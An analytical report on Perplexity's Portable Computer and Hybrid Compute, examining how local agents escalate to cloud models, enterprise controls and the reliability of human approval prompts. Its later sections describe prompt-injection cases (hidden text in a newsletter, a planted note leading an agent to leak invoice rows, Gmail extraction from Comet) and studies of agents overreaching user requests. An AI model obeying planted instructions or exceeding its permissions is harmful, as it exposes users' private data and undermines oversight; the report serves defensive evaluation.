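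The local model can seem to need help more often than it does. It completed about 60 of every 100 benchmark tasks without advice. With advice, it completed about 13 of the remaining 40 or so, assuming the advice never made it fail a task it would otherwise have completed. A user who sees the prompt can't tell whether the model would succeed alone, succeed only with advice, or fail either way, because the agent doesn't show what its own answer would have been.

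The agent's threshold for asking to use the cloud also matters. An agent that asks at the first sign of difficulty will complete more tasks and use more paid credits, but it will interrupt its user more often and send more text to the cloud. Perplexity presumably influences this threshold through how it trains the model and writes the harness. Users can refuse each request, but Tom's Guide describes no way for them to adjust the threshold.

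Zeeb argues that the tasks for which people most want the cloud are also the most sensitive, and this is true of much of Pellow's folder. The calculations that a small model is most likely to get wrong combine her purchases, income and plans. If she refuses to send them to the cloud, she has to accept a weaker answer or pay an accountant. But Zeeb's claim is too broad, because a question about an obscure tax rule can be very hard and reveal nothing about the person who asks it.

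## The objection that a user's consent is not a company's control

The permission step suits someone like Ruth Pellow, the invented investor, who owns her papers and is harmed if they leak. But when an employee runs Portable Computer on an employer's documents, the employee answers the prompt and the employer bears most of the harm from a leak. Two consultants raised this problem in Computerworld's *Perplexity's on-device AI offering promises data control and lower token costs* (August 2026).

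Aman Mahapatra of Tribeca Softtech objected that a user may consent to a transfer while the company's administrators have no deterministic way to block it. A deterministic control gives the same result every time, regardless of who the user is or what the model proposes. Justin Greis of Acceligence said a company needs the power to stop the agent from asking at all. The article also quotes Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, but his comments were about price and don't support the objection about control.

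Greis's demand is stricter than Mahapatra's. A firewall that blocks every transfer would meet Mahapatra's demand, but the agent may keep asking for permission, and employees will approve requests that then fail. Greis wants the agent to stop asking. The software must then treat the answer as no, because if it assumed yes, it would send work to the cloud without asking, like the router Perplexity showed in June.

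### The argument in premises

Suppose an invented accounting firm with 40 employees prepares Pellow's tax return, and its rules forbid staff to send clients' papers to outside AI services. One of the employees, Owen Tsai, runs Portable Computer on her folder. The local model gets stuck on the fund question and asks him whether it may consult a cloud model. The consultants' case then runs as follows:

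1. The data belongs to the company, which decides where it may go.
2. The employee answers the prompt.
3. The employee's interest is to finish the task.
4. Therefore the company's rule holds only as often as employees apply it.

Even occasional lapses add up. If each of the 40 employees sees one prompt about client data every working day, the firm has 200 prompts a week. If employees follow the rule 99% of the time, they approve two transfers a week that break it, or about 100 in a working year of 50 weeks. At 99.9%, they still approve ten a year, and one may be enough to lose a client.

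The objection fails for Pellow working at home, because she has no employer whose rule she could break. An administrator's lock would only let someone else overrule her about her own papers. Tom's Guide expects the likely users to include enthusiasts and developers as well as companies, so the objection doesn't apply to a good part of the market.

The premise doesn't quite hold at the accounting firm either, since the papers are Pellow's and the firm holds them in confidence. This makes the objection stronger, because Tsai can't waive Pellow's confidentiality and his employer probably can't without asking her. A self-employed accountant is a harder case. The same person is both user and administrator and could undo any lock, so a lock would do little for the client.

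In all the launch reports, the user approves cloud use. A company might prefer to send each request to a supervisor or compliance officer, who would know the rules better and have less reason to hurry. That would make the tool much slower, and no launch report mentions this option.

The firm could also leave cloud escalation off when it sets up Tsai's machine. But unless the firm can lock that setting, Tsai can turn on escalation the first time the agent gets stuck.

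The premise about what the employee wants is the weakest. Tsai would like to finish the return, but he also wants to keep his job, and he may care more about Pellow's privacy than his managers do. A firm that checks its logs and disciplines people for breaches can make caution the easier choice.

The argument holds even for a careful employee, because Tsai may not know that the rule applies. The prompt shows him the text that would leave the machine, but not the firm's contract with Pellow, which might forbid sharing her information with any third party. The shortened fund question looks harmless because it has no name or account number, but sending it could still break that contract.

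The conclusion follows, but it also applies to most confidentiality rules. Tsai can already email the whole folder to the wrong address, and his firm mostly relies on him not to. But he would have to choose the files and the recipient himself, whereas Portable Computer's agent writes the text, picks the destination and asks him to agree. It may do this several times in a task, and people tend to read such requests less carefully as they multiply.

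A ban can fail because users find a way around it. Scaled Agile's *Introducing Perplexity Computer*, a guide for managers considering a trial of the cloud agent, gives the same warning about approval steps that cause too much friction. If Tsai can't consult a cloud model through Portable Computer, he can type the question into a chatbot on his phone, where no classifier marks the account number and his employer has no record. A firm that bars escalation therefore has to give its staff another way to get hard questions answered.

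### What Perplexity's reply answers

Beejoli Shah replied for Perplexity that cloud escalation is opt-in and that each approval covers a single use. For a company, this means that a new installation won't offer to send client data until someone has chosen to allow it, and that a mistaken approval exposes only one passage of text.

Shah's answer addresses the worry that one careless yes might open the whole folder to the cloud. It describes how much a permitted transfer includes, but Mahapatra and Greis asked who can forbid the transfer. Single-use approval also gives employees more decisions to make, since ten transfers need ten answers. Each mistake does less damage, but the firm still depends on Tsai to decide correctly each time.

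Reports of the August launch describe the opt-in as the user's choice. A company-level opt-in would have answered the objection, because an administrator could have declined to enable escalation for the whole firm and no employee would have seen a prompt. Perplexity introduced an enterprise opt-in later, with its Mac release.

### Did the enterprise plans have a switch?

Perplexity meant Portable Computer for companies from the first day and included it in its enterprise plans. Nuñez reports that the executive who demonstrated the app to the press ran infrastructure and enterprise engineering. Perplexity had been selling its cloud agent to companies since March, competing directly with Microsoft and Salesforce, as VentureBeat (2026) reported.

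Perplexity also had some administrator controls to build on. The newsletter article *When AI Agents Hit The Enterprise Wall* describes a set that the company introduced in February, with permissions for individual features, full logs of AI-generated responses, limits on sign-ups and usage guidelines. Administrators could also choose which AI models employees could use. *Perplexity Computer Agent Security Risks*, an assessment of the cloud agent by the security vendor Adversa AI, adds that administrators could restrict the agent's connectors.

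If the model list also governed escalations from Portable Computer, an administrator could have cut the 15 or more frontier models down to one approved provider, or to none. The feature permissions might have allowed the same restrictions. But none of the launch coverage connects these controls to the local app, and the logs would have shown a forbidden transfer only after it had happened.

Perplexity's enterprise plans probably had no setting at launch that let administrators bar a transfer. The best evidence is Shah's reply on the company's behalf to the complaint that administrators couldn't do this. The obvious response would have been to name the setting, but Shah talked about the user's approvals instead. This doesn't settle the matter, because reporters cut what spokespeople tell them.

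Without a company-level control, a firm could still refuse to install Portable Computer. That would rule out any cloud use through the product, but the firm would also lose the work that never leaves the machine. This includes reading confidential papers in place, which is the product's main attraction.

### Three ways to bar a transfer

A company that wants the local agent without the cloud has three main kinds of control to choose from.

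| Control | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Managed-device setting | Every cloud escalation from the app, and the prompt itself | Other apps, machines the company doesn't manage, and connectors unless the setting covers them |
| Network block on the cloud address | Every connection from the company's network to that address | Machines on other networks, and transfers through permitted services such as Slack |
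| Data-loss-prevention rule | Text that matches a pattern or carries a confidential label | Reworded text, and encrypted traffic that the company can't read |

**A managed-device setting** is an administrator policy that the company's device-management software writes to each machine, where ordinary users can't change it. The app reads the policy at startup. If the policy forbids escalation, the harness never assembles the outbound context or shows a prompt, and the local model handles the task without the cloud. Of the three controls, only this one provides what Greis asked for.

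A company-controlled setting needs Perplexity's help, because it has no effect unless the app checks for it. The technique is old, even on Linux, the only system that Portable Computer supported in August. Google's Chrome browser, for instance, reads company policies on Linux from a protected folder that ordinary users can't edit. But developers often have full administrator rights on their own machines, which allow them to edit that folder too.

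The company also can't apply the setting to a machine it doesn't know about. An employee could pay for a personal Pro plan and run the agent on a gaming PC at home, with work files copied from the office. *When AI Agents Hit The Enterprise Wall* cites Gartner's advice that organisations should keep an inventory of AI agents, including those that nobody approved. Without that inventory, a firm can't tell which agents its settings cover.

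**A network block** works without Perplexity's cooperation. The company's firewall refuses connections to the address that receives escalations, whatever Tsai clicks and however the app is built. eSecurity Planet's *Perplexity Comet Browser Bug Leaks Local Files via AI Prompt Injection* recommends a broader block for companies that use AI browsers, combining a list of permitted domains with limits on outgoing traffic. Such a list would also stop an upload to an address that no one had thought to forbid.

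To block escalations at its firewall, the firm has to block the right address. According to Zeeb, an escalated step goes to Perplexity's cloud, so blocking OpenAI's or Anthropic's servers would probably have no effect. But the app presumably also contacts Perplexity for other reasons, such as confirming the subscription. If escalations share an address with those checks, the firewall can't separate them by address alone, and a block might stop the app from working at all. Perplexity could solve this fairly easily by giving escalations their own address and publishing it.

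An office firewall doesn't protect a laptop at home unless the company forces the laptop's traffic through its own network. This limit hardly matters for a DGX Spark that stays on a desk, but it matters more for a portable PC with a large enough graphics card.

**A data-loss-prevention rule** blocks outgoing material based on its contents or source. The company's software stops anything that matches a pattern, such as the nine digits of a US Social Security number, or that comes from a file labeled confidential. This check resembles the classifier in Portable Computer's gate, but the company writes the rules and Tsai can't dismiss the result.

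This is the most appealing of the three controls, because it would let Tsai ask about an obscure tax rule but stop him from sending an account number. It is also the easiest to bypass. Like the classifier, it could catch Pellow's account number but would probably miss her divorce. Labeling the original file may not help either, since the agent sends new text written from the file, and that text doesn't automatically carry the label.

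Such a rule is deterministic only in the sense that the same text always gets the same result. The model can generate many wordings of the same fact, and the firm can't list them all.

The software also has to be able to read the text. It can do this on the machine before encryption, if it supports the app, or on the network, if the company decrypts its employees' traffic. Some apps refuse to connect when they detect the decryption. For the cloud version of Computer, Adversa AI found no documented check of this kind on the content the agent sends out, so a company had to supply its own.

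Nvidia was working on something close to combining these controls. It says OpenShell, its software for running agents safely, can set what an agent may do, send queries to local models according to privacy policies, and disguise personal information in queries that go to the cloud. But Nvidia describes the policies as the user's. They would answer Mahapatra's objection only if an administrator could write them and the user couldn't change them.

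For the accounting firm, a locked setting in the app would be the best main control, with a network block as a backup in case the setting fails. The content rule is more useful for connectors, where the firm wants some messages to go out. If Perplexity offers no such setting, the firm will have to rely on the network block alone and put up with prompts that have no effect even when users approve them.

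All three have a drawback that the critics' argument leaves out. A firm that bars every escalation loses the cloud model's help on harmless questions as well as sensitive ones.

### How Apple lets an employer forbid the question

Apple dealt with nearly the same problem in December 2024, when iOS 18.2 and macOS 15.2 allowed Siri to pass requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT. Apple's own models handle the requests they can. When Siri determines that ChatGPT would give a better answer, the user must by default approve the request before it is sent. In Portable Computer, too, a built-in system proposes using an outside model and the user agrees or refuses.

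Apple released the feature with a restriction for employers and schools, listed in its device-management documentation as *allowExternalIntelligenceIntegrations*. When an administrator sets it to false, Siri can't use outside cloud-based intelligence services. The user has nothing to approve, so the restriction satisfies both Mahapatra and Greis. On iPhones, it requires a supervised device, usually one that the organisation owns and has enrolled in its management system.

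The documentation also describes two settings that restrict the outside service without blocking it. One stops users from signing in, so their requests are sent without a personal account. The other, added in early 2025, limits requests to a single workspace, such as the company's own ChatGPT account. An employer can therefore let staff use the outside model under a contract it has negotiated, such as one that limits how long the provider keeps the text.

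Portable Computer could benefit from an equivalent of all three. The workspace limit may be the most valuable, because the app can reach models from several companies and an employer may have a contract with only one. Tsai's firm might let him ask its approved provider about Pellow's fund but not let him send the same text to any of a dozen others.

The Apple restriction also has gaps. It covers Siri's link to outside services, so Tsai could still open ChatGPT in a browser unless the firm blocked the site too. It doesn't cover requests that Apple's software sends to Apple's own servers, which an employer has to consider separately. Apple does have the advantage of making the operating system that enforces the restriction, while Perplexity would have to rely on its app to apply a setting that another company's system protects.

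Still, Apple's system shows that a product can combine user consent with employer control. Administrators decide whether users may be asked, and where they allow it, the user decides about each request. The August design therefore can't be defended by arguing that Perplexity had to choose between the two.

### Closed code

A locked setting would protect the accounting firm only if the app enforced it, and the firm can't read the app's code to check. Zeeb's objection to closed code therefore applies to an employer's lock as well as to the classifier.

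Zeeb's article ranks Vellum's own assistant above all the others it discusses, so the objection deserves slightly less weight. But the article also praises a competing product, calling Portable Computer's permission step "a genuinely well-designed trust boundary". Riethmüller, who had no competing product to sell, had already made a similar complaint about the June orchestrator.

Open code would let the firm's security staff see when the harness contacts the cloud, which details the classifier looks for and whether any code path bypasses the permission prompt. They would also have to confirm that the program they install matches the code they read. Even then, the code would not show them what happens on Perplexity's servers. Perplexity has said it plans to open-source its 53-task benchmark, which would help others check its scores but not its permission step.

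The firm can learn a fair amount without the code. It could fill a folder with invented clients, each with a distinctive name and account number, and run the agent on it for a week while recording its network traffic. If the staff can decrypt the traffic, they can search for the invented names and compare what left the machine with what the prompts showed. Otherwise, they can at least count the connections the app makes while escalation is off.

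A test like this can prove that the app leaks, but finding no leak in a week doesn't rule one out, because a rare fault might not appear in that time and an update could change the app's behaviour the next day. An independent auditor with access to the code could check more than the test can, and Perplexity could arrange that under a confidentiality agreement without publishing anything. A network block requires the least trust, because the firm runs the firewall itself and can check that it works.

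## How much protection an approval prompt gives

When no employer's setting or firewall blocks an escalation, the last safeguard is the person reading the prompt. As of early December 2026, nobody outside Perplexity seems to have published a test of Portable Computer's permission gate, so there is no figure for how often users refuse requests they should refuse. The nearest outside test is Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), an audit of Perplexity's AI browser that the company commissioned before launching it. The audit examined what planted text could make the browser's assistant do, but did not examine how people answer prompts.

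The evidence on how people respond to approval prompts therefore comes from other products. Coding agents are the closest match, because they also interrupt tasks to ask permission for actions that are usually harmless. Portable Computer's prompt should be easier to read, because it uses sentences where coding agents often show commands, and it probably appears less often. But the user has to make a more personal judgement. A command that wipes a disk is dangerous for anyone, while only Ruth Pellow knows whether she minds a cloud model reading about her divorce.

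### Browser warnings

Laboratory studies in the 2000s suggested that most people ignore security warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) tested this in everyday browsing, using telemetry (usage data that browsers collect from people who agree to share it) to record what happened after 25,405,944 warnings in Firefox and Chrome. For each type of warning, they calculated a click-through rate, the share of warnings that people bypassed to reach the page.

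| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware: the site may infect the computer | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing: the site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL: the browser can't verify a secure connection to the site | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded most of these warnings, but in both browsers they bypassed SSL warnings at least three times as often as malware warnings. One likely reason is that nearly every malware warning was correct, while many SSL warnings came from harmless mistakes in a site's set-up. People who have seen many false alarms have some reason to ignore the next warning. Portable Computer's requests to use the cloud are probably more like SSL warnings, since most of the text they show will be fine to send.

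Design seems to matter too. Firefox's SSL warning had a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title, and people bypassed it less than half as often as Chrome's. But the browsers also differed in other ways. Firefox could remember an exception, so regular visitors to a site stopped seeing the warning, and Chrome let nobody bypass the warning on certain important sites. Akhawe and Felt estimated that Chrome's restriction alone could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

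Stronger evidence comes from a later field experiment in which Felt, Ainslie and colleagues redesigned Chrome's warning. Nearly 30% more users chose the safe option, but the team failed to make the warning well understood, as it had aimed to do. A design can evidently lead people to choose the safe option without understanding the risk. That is useful when leaving the page is almost always right, but Pellow sometimes has good reason to say yes, and a frightening prompt would then only deprive her of the help.

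Several smaller findings apply more directly:

- People opened Chrome's "Help me understand" link on only 1.6% of SSL warnings. Portable Computer's prompt therefore needs to show the outgoing text itself, as Perplexity says it does, and not leave it behind a link.
- Extra clicks did little. Bypassing Firefox's SSL warning took three, and 84% of the people who made the first two also made the third.
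- Of the people who bypassed Chrome's SSL warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds.
- People bypassed the most common SSL error in Chrome 81.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for expired certificates, and they did it faster.

Akhawe and Felt read the last result as a sign of warning fatigue and advised designers to limit how many warnings people see. They also found that Linux users bypassed some warnings far more often than others did. In Firefox, Linux users bypassed 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. Portable Computer's first users all ran Linux. But the pattern reversed for Chrome's malware warnings, so these results don't establish that technical users are generally careless.

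### Claude Code's users

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. It also warned of approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests with less attention as the requests increase. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

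A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most commands are safe to approve. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, which is more telling because it shows that they do object to some things, though rejecting a plan may just mean asking for a different approach. Plans appear less often than commands and describe the work in ordinary language.

Many users also avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Portable Computer's approvals are single-use, so users can't choose "don't ask again" for cloud models. A tired user can still turn escalation off, but clicking yes is quicker.

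The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to 9%. They seem to have moved from checking each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in. That can be sensible for code, since a programmer can usually restore it, but it doesn't work for a cloud escalation, which nobody can undo.

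To measure attention directly, Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic changed one ordinary approval prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Those results are alarming, but they probably overstate the problem for someone like Pellow. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier browser study in which more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, some of the decline may reflect fast clickers reaching their fiftieth prompt sooner. And Anthropic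 was promoting auto mode, its replacement for the prompts, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

### Other studies of approval

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied people outside the software industry, who are more like Pellow than programmers are. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions. About a third let the agent read private messages, and the same share let it read recent bank transactions.

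The average partly reflects disagreement about what counts as harm. The most popular unrequested action was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 approved. Excluding that call, the group blocked about 68%.

Another 35 participants first set standing rules for four kinds of action: allow, ask or never. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, postponing most of the decisions. They later approved 67% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve every action. Yan's experiment doesn't show why the rates differed, but the result is relevant to Portable Computer's opt-in, because users who enable escalation are also choosing to be asked later, which doesn't guarantee that they will answer carefully.

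The content of the prompt can help. In Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's requests, with 20 people assigned to each of four designs:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
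| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last step, which only rearranged that information, may have had no effect, because the uncertainty range around the difference included zero. The researchers call the whole analysis exploratory.

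Portable Computer's prompt already shows more than a filename and a recipient, but the launch coverage doesn't mention any reminder of the user's original limits or of what the user has already sent. If Pellow were asked in the afternoon to approve a question about divorce, a reminder that she had approved a question that morning about selling a fund would help her see what the new question adds to what she has already sent.

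These experiments may overstate how much protection prompts give. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, as were 7 of Yan's 18, so participants had plenty of chances to notice a problem. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among many safe ones and caught it far less often. The tasks differed in other ways too, but spotting a confidential passage among a hundred harmless ones is more like Anthropic's test.

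None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what happens over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, and they wrote 22% fewer comments per review. The code may have improved, and the researchers don't claim to have established the cause. But approval of human-written code fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

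People's own accounts are consistent with this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, just under half said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Yet 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Keeping to that rule requires noticing sensitive data whenever it appears in a request, which is hard for someone who skims.

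### A year of requests

Suppose, for illustration, that a Portable Computer user receives 2,000 escalation requests in a year, or about eight per working day, and 1 in 100 contains something confidential. If the user approves 93% of requests whatever they contain, about 19 of the 20 confidential requests would go to the cloud.

The assumption that users approve requests "whatever they contain" is pessimistic. A user who approves 93% of requests refuses 140 of them, and a perfectly careful user could include all 20 confidential ones in that number, so the approval rate alone is compatible with no leaks. Protection depends on the share of confidential requests that the user catches. At the rate of Anthropic's testers, about 17 of the 20 would get through, and at the rate of Yan's participants, about 8 would.

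The personal-information classifier could help by showing the user which requests to check. Suppose it flags 16 of the 20 confidential requests, along with 5% of the 1,980 harmless ones. The user then sees 115 flagged requests, about two a week, and has time to read them carefully. If the user refuses three-quarters of the flagged confidential requests, 4 of those 16 are still sent. The user also approves 93% of the 4 confidential requests that the classifier missed, as before. The number of confidential requests sent falls from about 19 to about 8.

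| Confidential requests flagged | Share of those the user approves | Confidential requests sent |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.6 |
| 16 of 20 | 25% | 7.7 |
| 16 of 20 | 0% | 3.7 |
| 10 of 20 | 25% | 11.8 |
| 10 of 20 | 0% | 9.3 |

If the classifier misses half of the confidential requests, a user who blocks every one it flags still sends more than nine to the cloud. This is a worry for details like Pellow's divorce.

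Making the classifier more sensitive would produce so many false alarms that the user would soon start clicking past the flags. If it flagged 40% of harmless requests, the user would see about 800 flags a year, and only about one in 50 would mark anything confidential.

Fewer prompts help even if the user's attention never improves. With 200 requests a year and the same share of confidential ones, the inattentive user sends about two confidential passages instead of 19. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires. In its simulations, safety peaks when the agent refers only some of its actions to the reviewer, because each extra prompt weakens attention to the others. Nobody has measured where that peak would lie for Portable Computer.

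### Planted instructions

The examples so far involve an honest agent and a tired user, but prompt injection adds a third party. Suppose Pellow's tax folder contains an investment newsletter in which someone has hidden text addressed to AI systems. The local model reads that text along with everything else in the folder. Perplexity says content in a local document can't authorise an escalation, so the hidden text can't substitute for Pellow's approval of a transfer.

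Software can guarantee this if the harness accepts approval only from a click in its own window and gives the model no way to produce that click. The newsletter then can't trigger an approval, whatever it contains, as long as the sandbox keeps the agent's tools from reaching the approval mechanism. Outsiders can't confirm that Perplexity built it this way, but the promise is plausible.

Even with this promise, the hidden text could lead the model to ask for cloud help it doesn't need, or to put Pellow's account number into the question. The gate would still work as intended, because it would show Pellow the request and she would really have authorised it by clicking yes. How well the model resists the hidden text determines whether it makes such a request and what it includes. If it does make one, Pellow has to notice the problem to stop it from going out.

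No simple rule can keep planted text from influencing a request, because the model has to read the documents to do its job. Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, and wrote that agents "unavoidably conflate instructions and data". The newsletter and Pellow's own request both reach the model as text.

Hossain and colleagues describe how a properly approved action can still disclose data the user meant to withhold. A user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into the report, which it then asks to send. The recipient is right and the filename looks ordinary, so a prompt showing only those details gives the user no reason to refuse. Portable Computer's prompt would do better here because it would show the rows themselves, but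 the user would have to read far enough to see them.

Models differ widely in how well they resist prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its own automatic reviewer and 19.03% without it. The ranking deserves some caution because Anthropic paid for the test and its models did best. All of these are frontier models, so the results are little guide to how well the 27-billion-parameter model that writes Portable Computer's requests would resist.

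A model can also include too much personal information without any attacker. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested 15 frontier agents on scenarios that tempted them to carry personal information into the wrong context. Twelve leaked information in more than half of them. One failure was disclosing many personal details in response to a vague instruction, a plausible mistake for an agent writing a question about someone's finances.

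An escalation sends the text to Perplexity's cloud and a model provider, so the attacker who planted the instruction normally doesn't receive it. Pellow loses some privacy, but the attacker doesn't get her account number. However, if the planted text is sent with the question, it might mislead the cloud model, whose advice then goes into her tax report.

Connectors are more attractive to a thief, because an email can go to anyone. In the Comet audit, Trail of Bits used four prompt-injection techniques to extract private information from a user's Gmail through the browser's assistant. Perplexity had commissioned the audit to find such flaws and later published its response. The audit is a good reason to test Portable Computer's connectors as well as its approval prompt, though it doesn't show that Portable Computer has the same weaknesses.

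### The case for asking anyway

If people miss so much, a company might prefer to let software decide, and Anthropic's experiment seems to support that. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 that it had allowed. Adding the testers' answers to auto mode would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

But those commands were clearly dangerous, and although software can learn to recognize such commands, it can't work out from a tax folder whether Pellow has told anyone about her divorce. Even trained reviewers may disagree about risk. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers labelling 125 agent actions agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Anthropic itself advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode when the stakes are high. In an earlier test, its classifier missed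 17% of a small set of real actions where the agent had overstepped.

A prompt also prevents the silent transfers that the June router would have allowed, and it gives even an inattentive user a chance to say no. If the agent asks for cloud help while it is only sorting PDFs by year, the request itself may be a sign that something is wrong. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 63.6% of respondents said they look more closely at requests they don't expect.

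The app can also record each answer. If it stores the approved text with the time and the user's name, Owen Tsai's firm can find out what it disclosed and tell the client. This is better than learning of the disclosure from someone else, though it doesn't undo the transfer. The record is less useful as proof of consent, because a one-second click and a click after careful reading look the same in a log unless the app also stores how long the user took.

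The time a user spends on approval prompts depends on how often the agent asks. At 33 seconds each, roughly the median for the most effective design in Hossain and colleagues' study, 2,000 requests a year would take more than 18 hours, which few people would keep up. 200 requests a year would take less than two hours, which seems reasonable for seeing everything that leaves a folder of tax papers. It is probably best to block account numbers and similar details automatically, with an override for the rare cases that need them, and to save the prompt for questions that only the user can judge.

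Perplexity or an employer could measure whether people still read approval requests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes occasionally showing reviewers a test request that contains a serious error, which the software blocks whatever they answer. Tsai's firm could do this with an invented client's account number and count how many employees refuse. The paper also recommends recording how long approvals take and how often people reject or edit a request. Pellow's original fund question is about 70 words long and takes most people at least 15 seconds to read, so an employee who approves passages of that length in two seconds isn't reading them.

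## How Perplexity extended the design to Macs from September 2026

Perplexity released Hybrid Compute, a feature of its Mac app, on 1 September 2026, a week after Portable Computer. It roughly follows the approach of asking about privacy once, at the start of a task, which spares users a long series of prompts. Hybrid Compute starts a task in the cloud and hands the private parts to a local model on the Mac, whereas Portable Computer starts on the user's machine and uses the cloud for help.

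### A task that starts in the cloud

*Your files stay put* (Nuñez, 2026) compares the system to a dispatcher. A frontier model in the cloud, the orchestrator, breaks the task into parts. Web research, long-range planning and heavy reasoning stay in the cloud. Any part that touches private files or acts on the Mac goes to a subagent, a helper agent that runs on the Mac with a local model. Jon Staff, who leads Perplexity's Mac and iPhone engineering, told reporters that none of the text in that part goes to the cloud.

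Suppose Ruth Pellow asks the Mac app to find unnecessary fees in her tax folder and compare her funds with cheaper ones. Before anything leaves the Mac, a check that Perplexity calls the Privacy Gate uses a classifier to scan what she is about to send for personal information. It flags the brokerage statements, which carry her name and account number. The app then lets her either split the task, so that the Mac processes the private files and the cloud does the rest, or upload everything anyway (Gangwar, 2026, *Perplexity can now split your tasks between the cloud and local AI*).

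Bonifacic adds that users can check the files the app proposes to hold back, in case it has missed one. Pellow could add a letter from her divorce lawyer, for example. She can also choose the models, but MacStories' *Perplexity Introduces ‘Hybrid Compute’ for Computer Agent on Apple Silicon Macs* notes that the user picks the orchestrator and Perplexity picks the other frontier models that help it. Pellow therefore doesn't fully control which companies receive the parts that go to the cloud.

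The review is a clear improvement on the June orchestrator, which was meant to separate private from harmless material by itself. But it still shows her less than Portable Computer's prompt does. She can see from the list of files which documents stay on the Mac, but not what the cloud models will learn about them from the rest of the task.

The bigger difference from Portable Computer arises when the classifier misses something. In Portable Computer, the user must approve every escalation, so they still see private details that weren't flagged. In Hybrid Compute, according to MacStories, the alert appears if the classifier detects sensitive information. A private file that it doesn't recognise could then go to the cloud unless Pellow notices the gap herself. Nuñez describes a dispatcher that gives the Mac anything that touches private files, which sounds safer, but software still has to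 decide which files are private, and that seems to be mainly the classifier's job.

In return, the agent can work without stopping. In one of Perplexity's demonstrations, an associate at a private equity firm had it rework a financial model against confidential projections and produce the fifth version of a slide deck. The task ran for about 40 minutes with no human input. An agent that asked at every hard step would probably have stalled. People tire of prompts quickly, so one careful decision may well give more protection than 20 hurried ones. But Pellow has to make that decision before she knows what the agent will find or need.

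She also has a reason to choose badly. Staff told Bonifacic that the output is "almost always" better when frontier models do all the work, and someone with a deadline may care more about the quality of the report than about the credits saved by splitting the task.

### What the cloud learns from a split task

A split keeps the files on the Mac, but the task still leaves it because the orchestrator needs an instruction to work from. The question "Should I sell the Larkmoor fund before my divorce?" reveals a good deal about the person asking, even though it contains no account number. The orchestrator may also need a reply from the subagent before it can plan the next step. Staff said the aim was to make anything shared with the orchestrator safe, so the classifier presumably checks these messages too.

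In another demonstration, a lawyer updated a brief using privileged case files on the Mac while a cloud agent searched public case law. Perplexity says only anonymised legal questions were sent to the cloud. That is plausible, and anonymising the questions is probably enough for most cases, but a question that omits the client's name can still identify the client if the dispute it describes is unique to one company.

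*How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) measures this kind of leak by testing what an observer can infer from the record of an agent's tool calls, which are its requests to search, open a file or use another program. The experimenters invent user profiles, then have one model play the user and another carry out the tasks with tools. An attacker model guesses the user's personal attributes from only what a given observer would see, and a further model compares the guesses with the profile.

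Hybrid Compute would be a good subject for such a test. Its orchestrator writes the plan, so it has the steps even if it never opens a file. An attentive observer who saw a request to compare joint account statements from before and after March, followed by a search on dividing pensions, would learn most of what Pellow wants to hide. Counting the account numbers that the classifier catches wouldn't reveal that problem.

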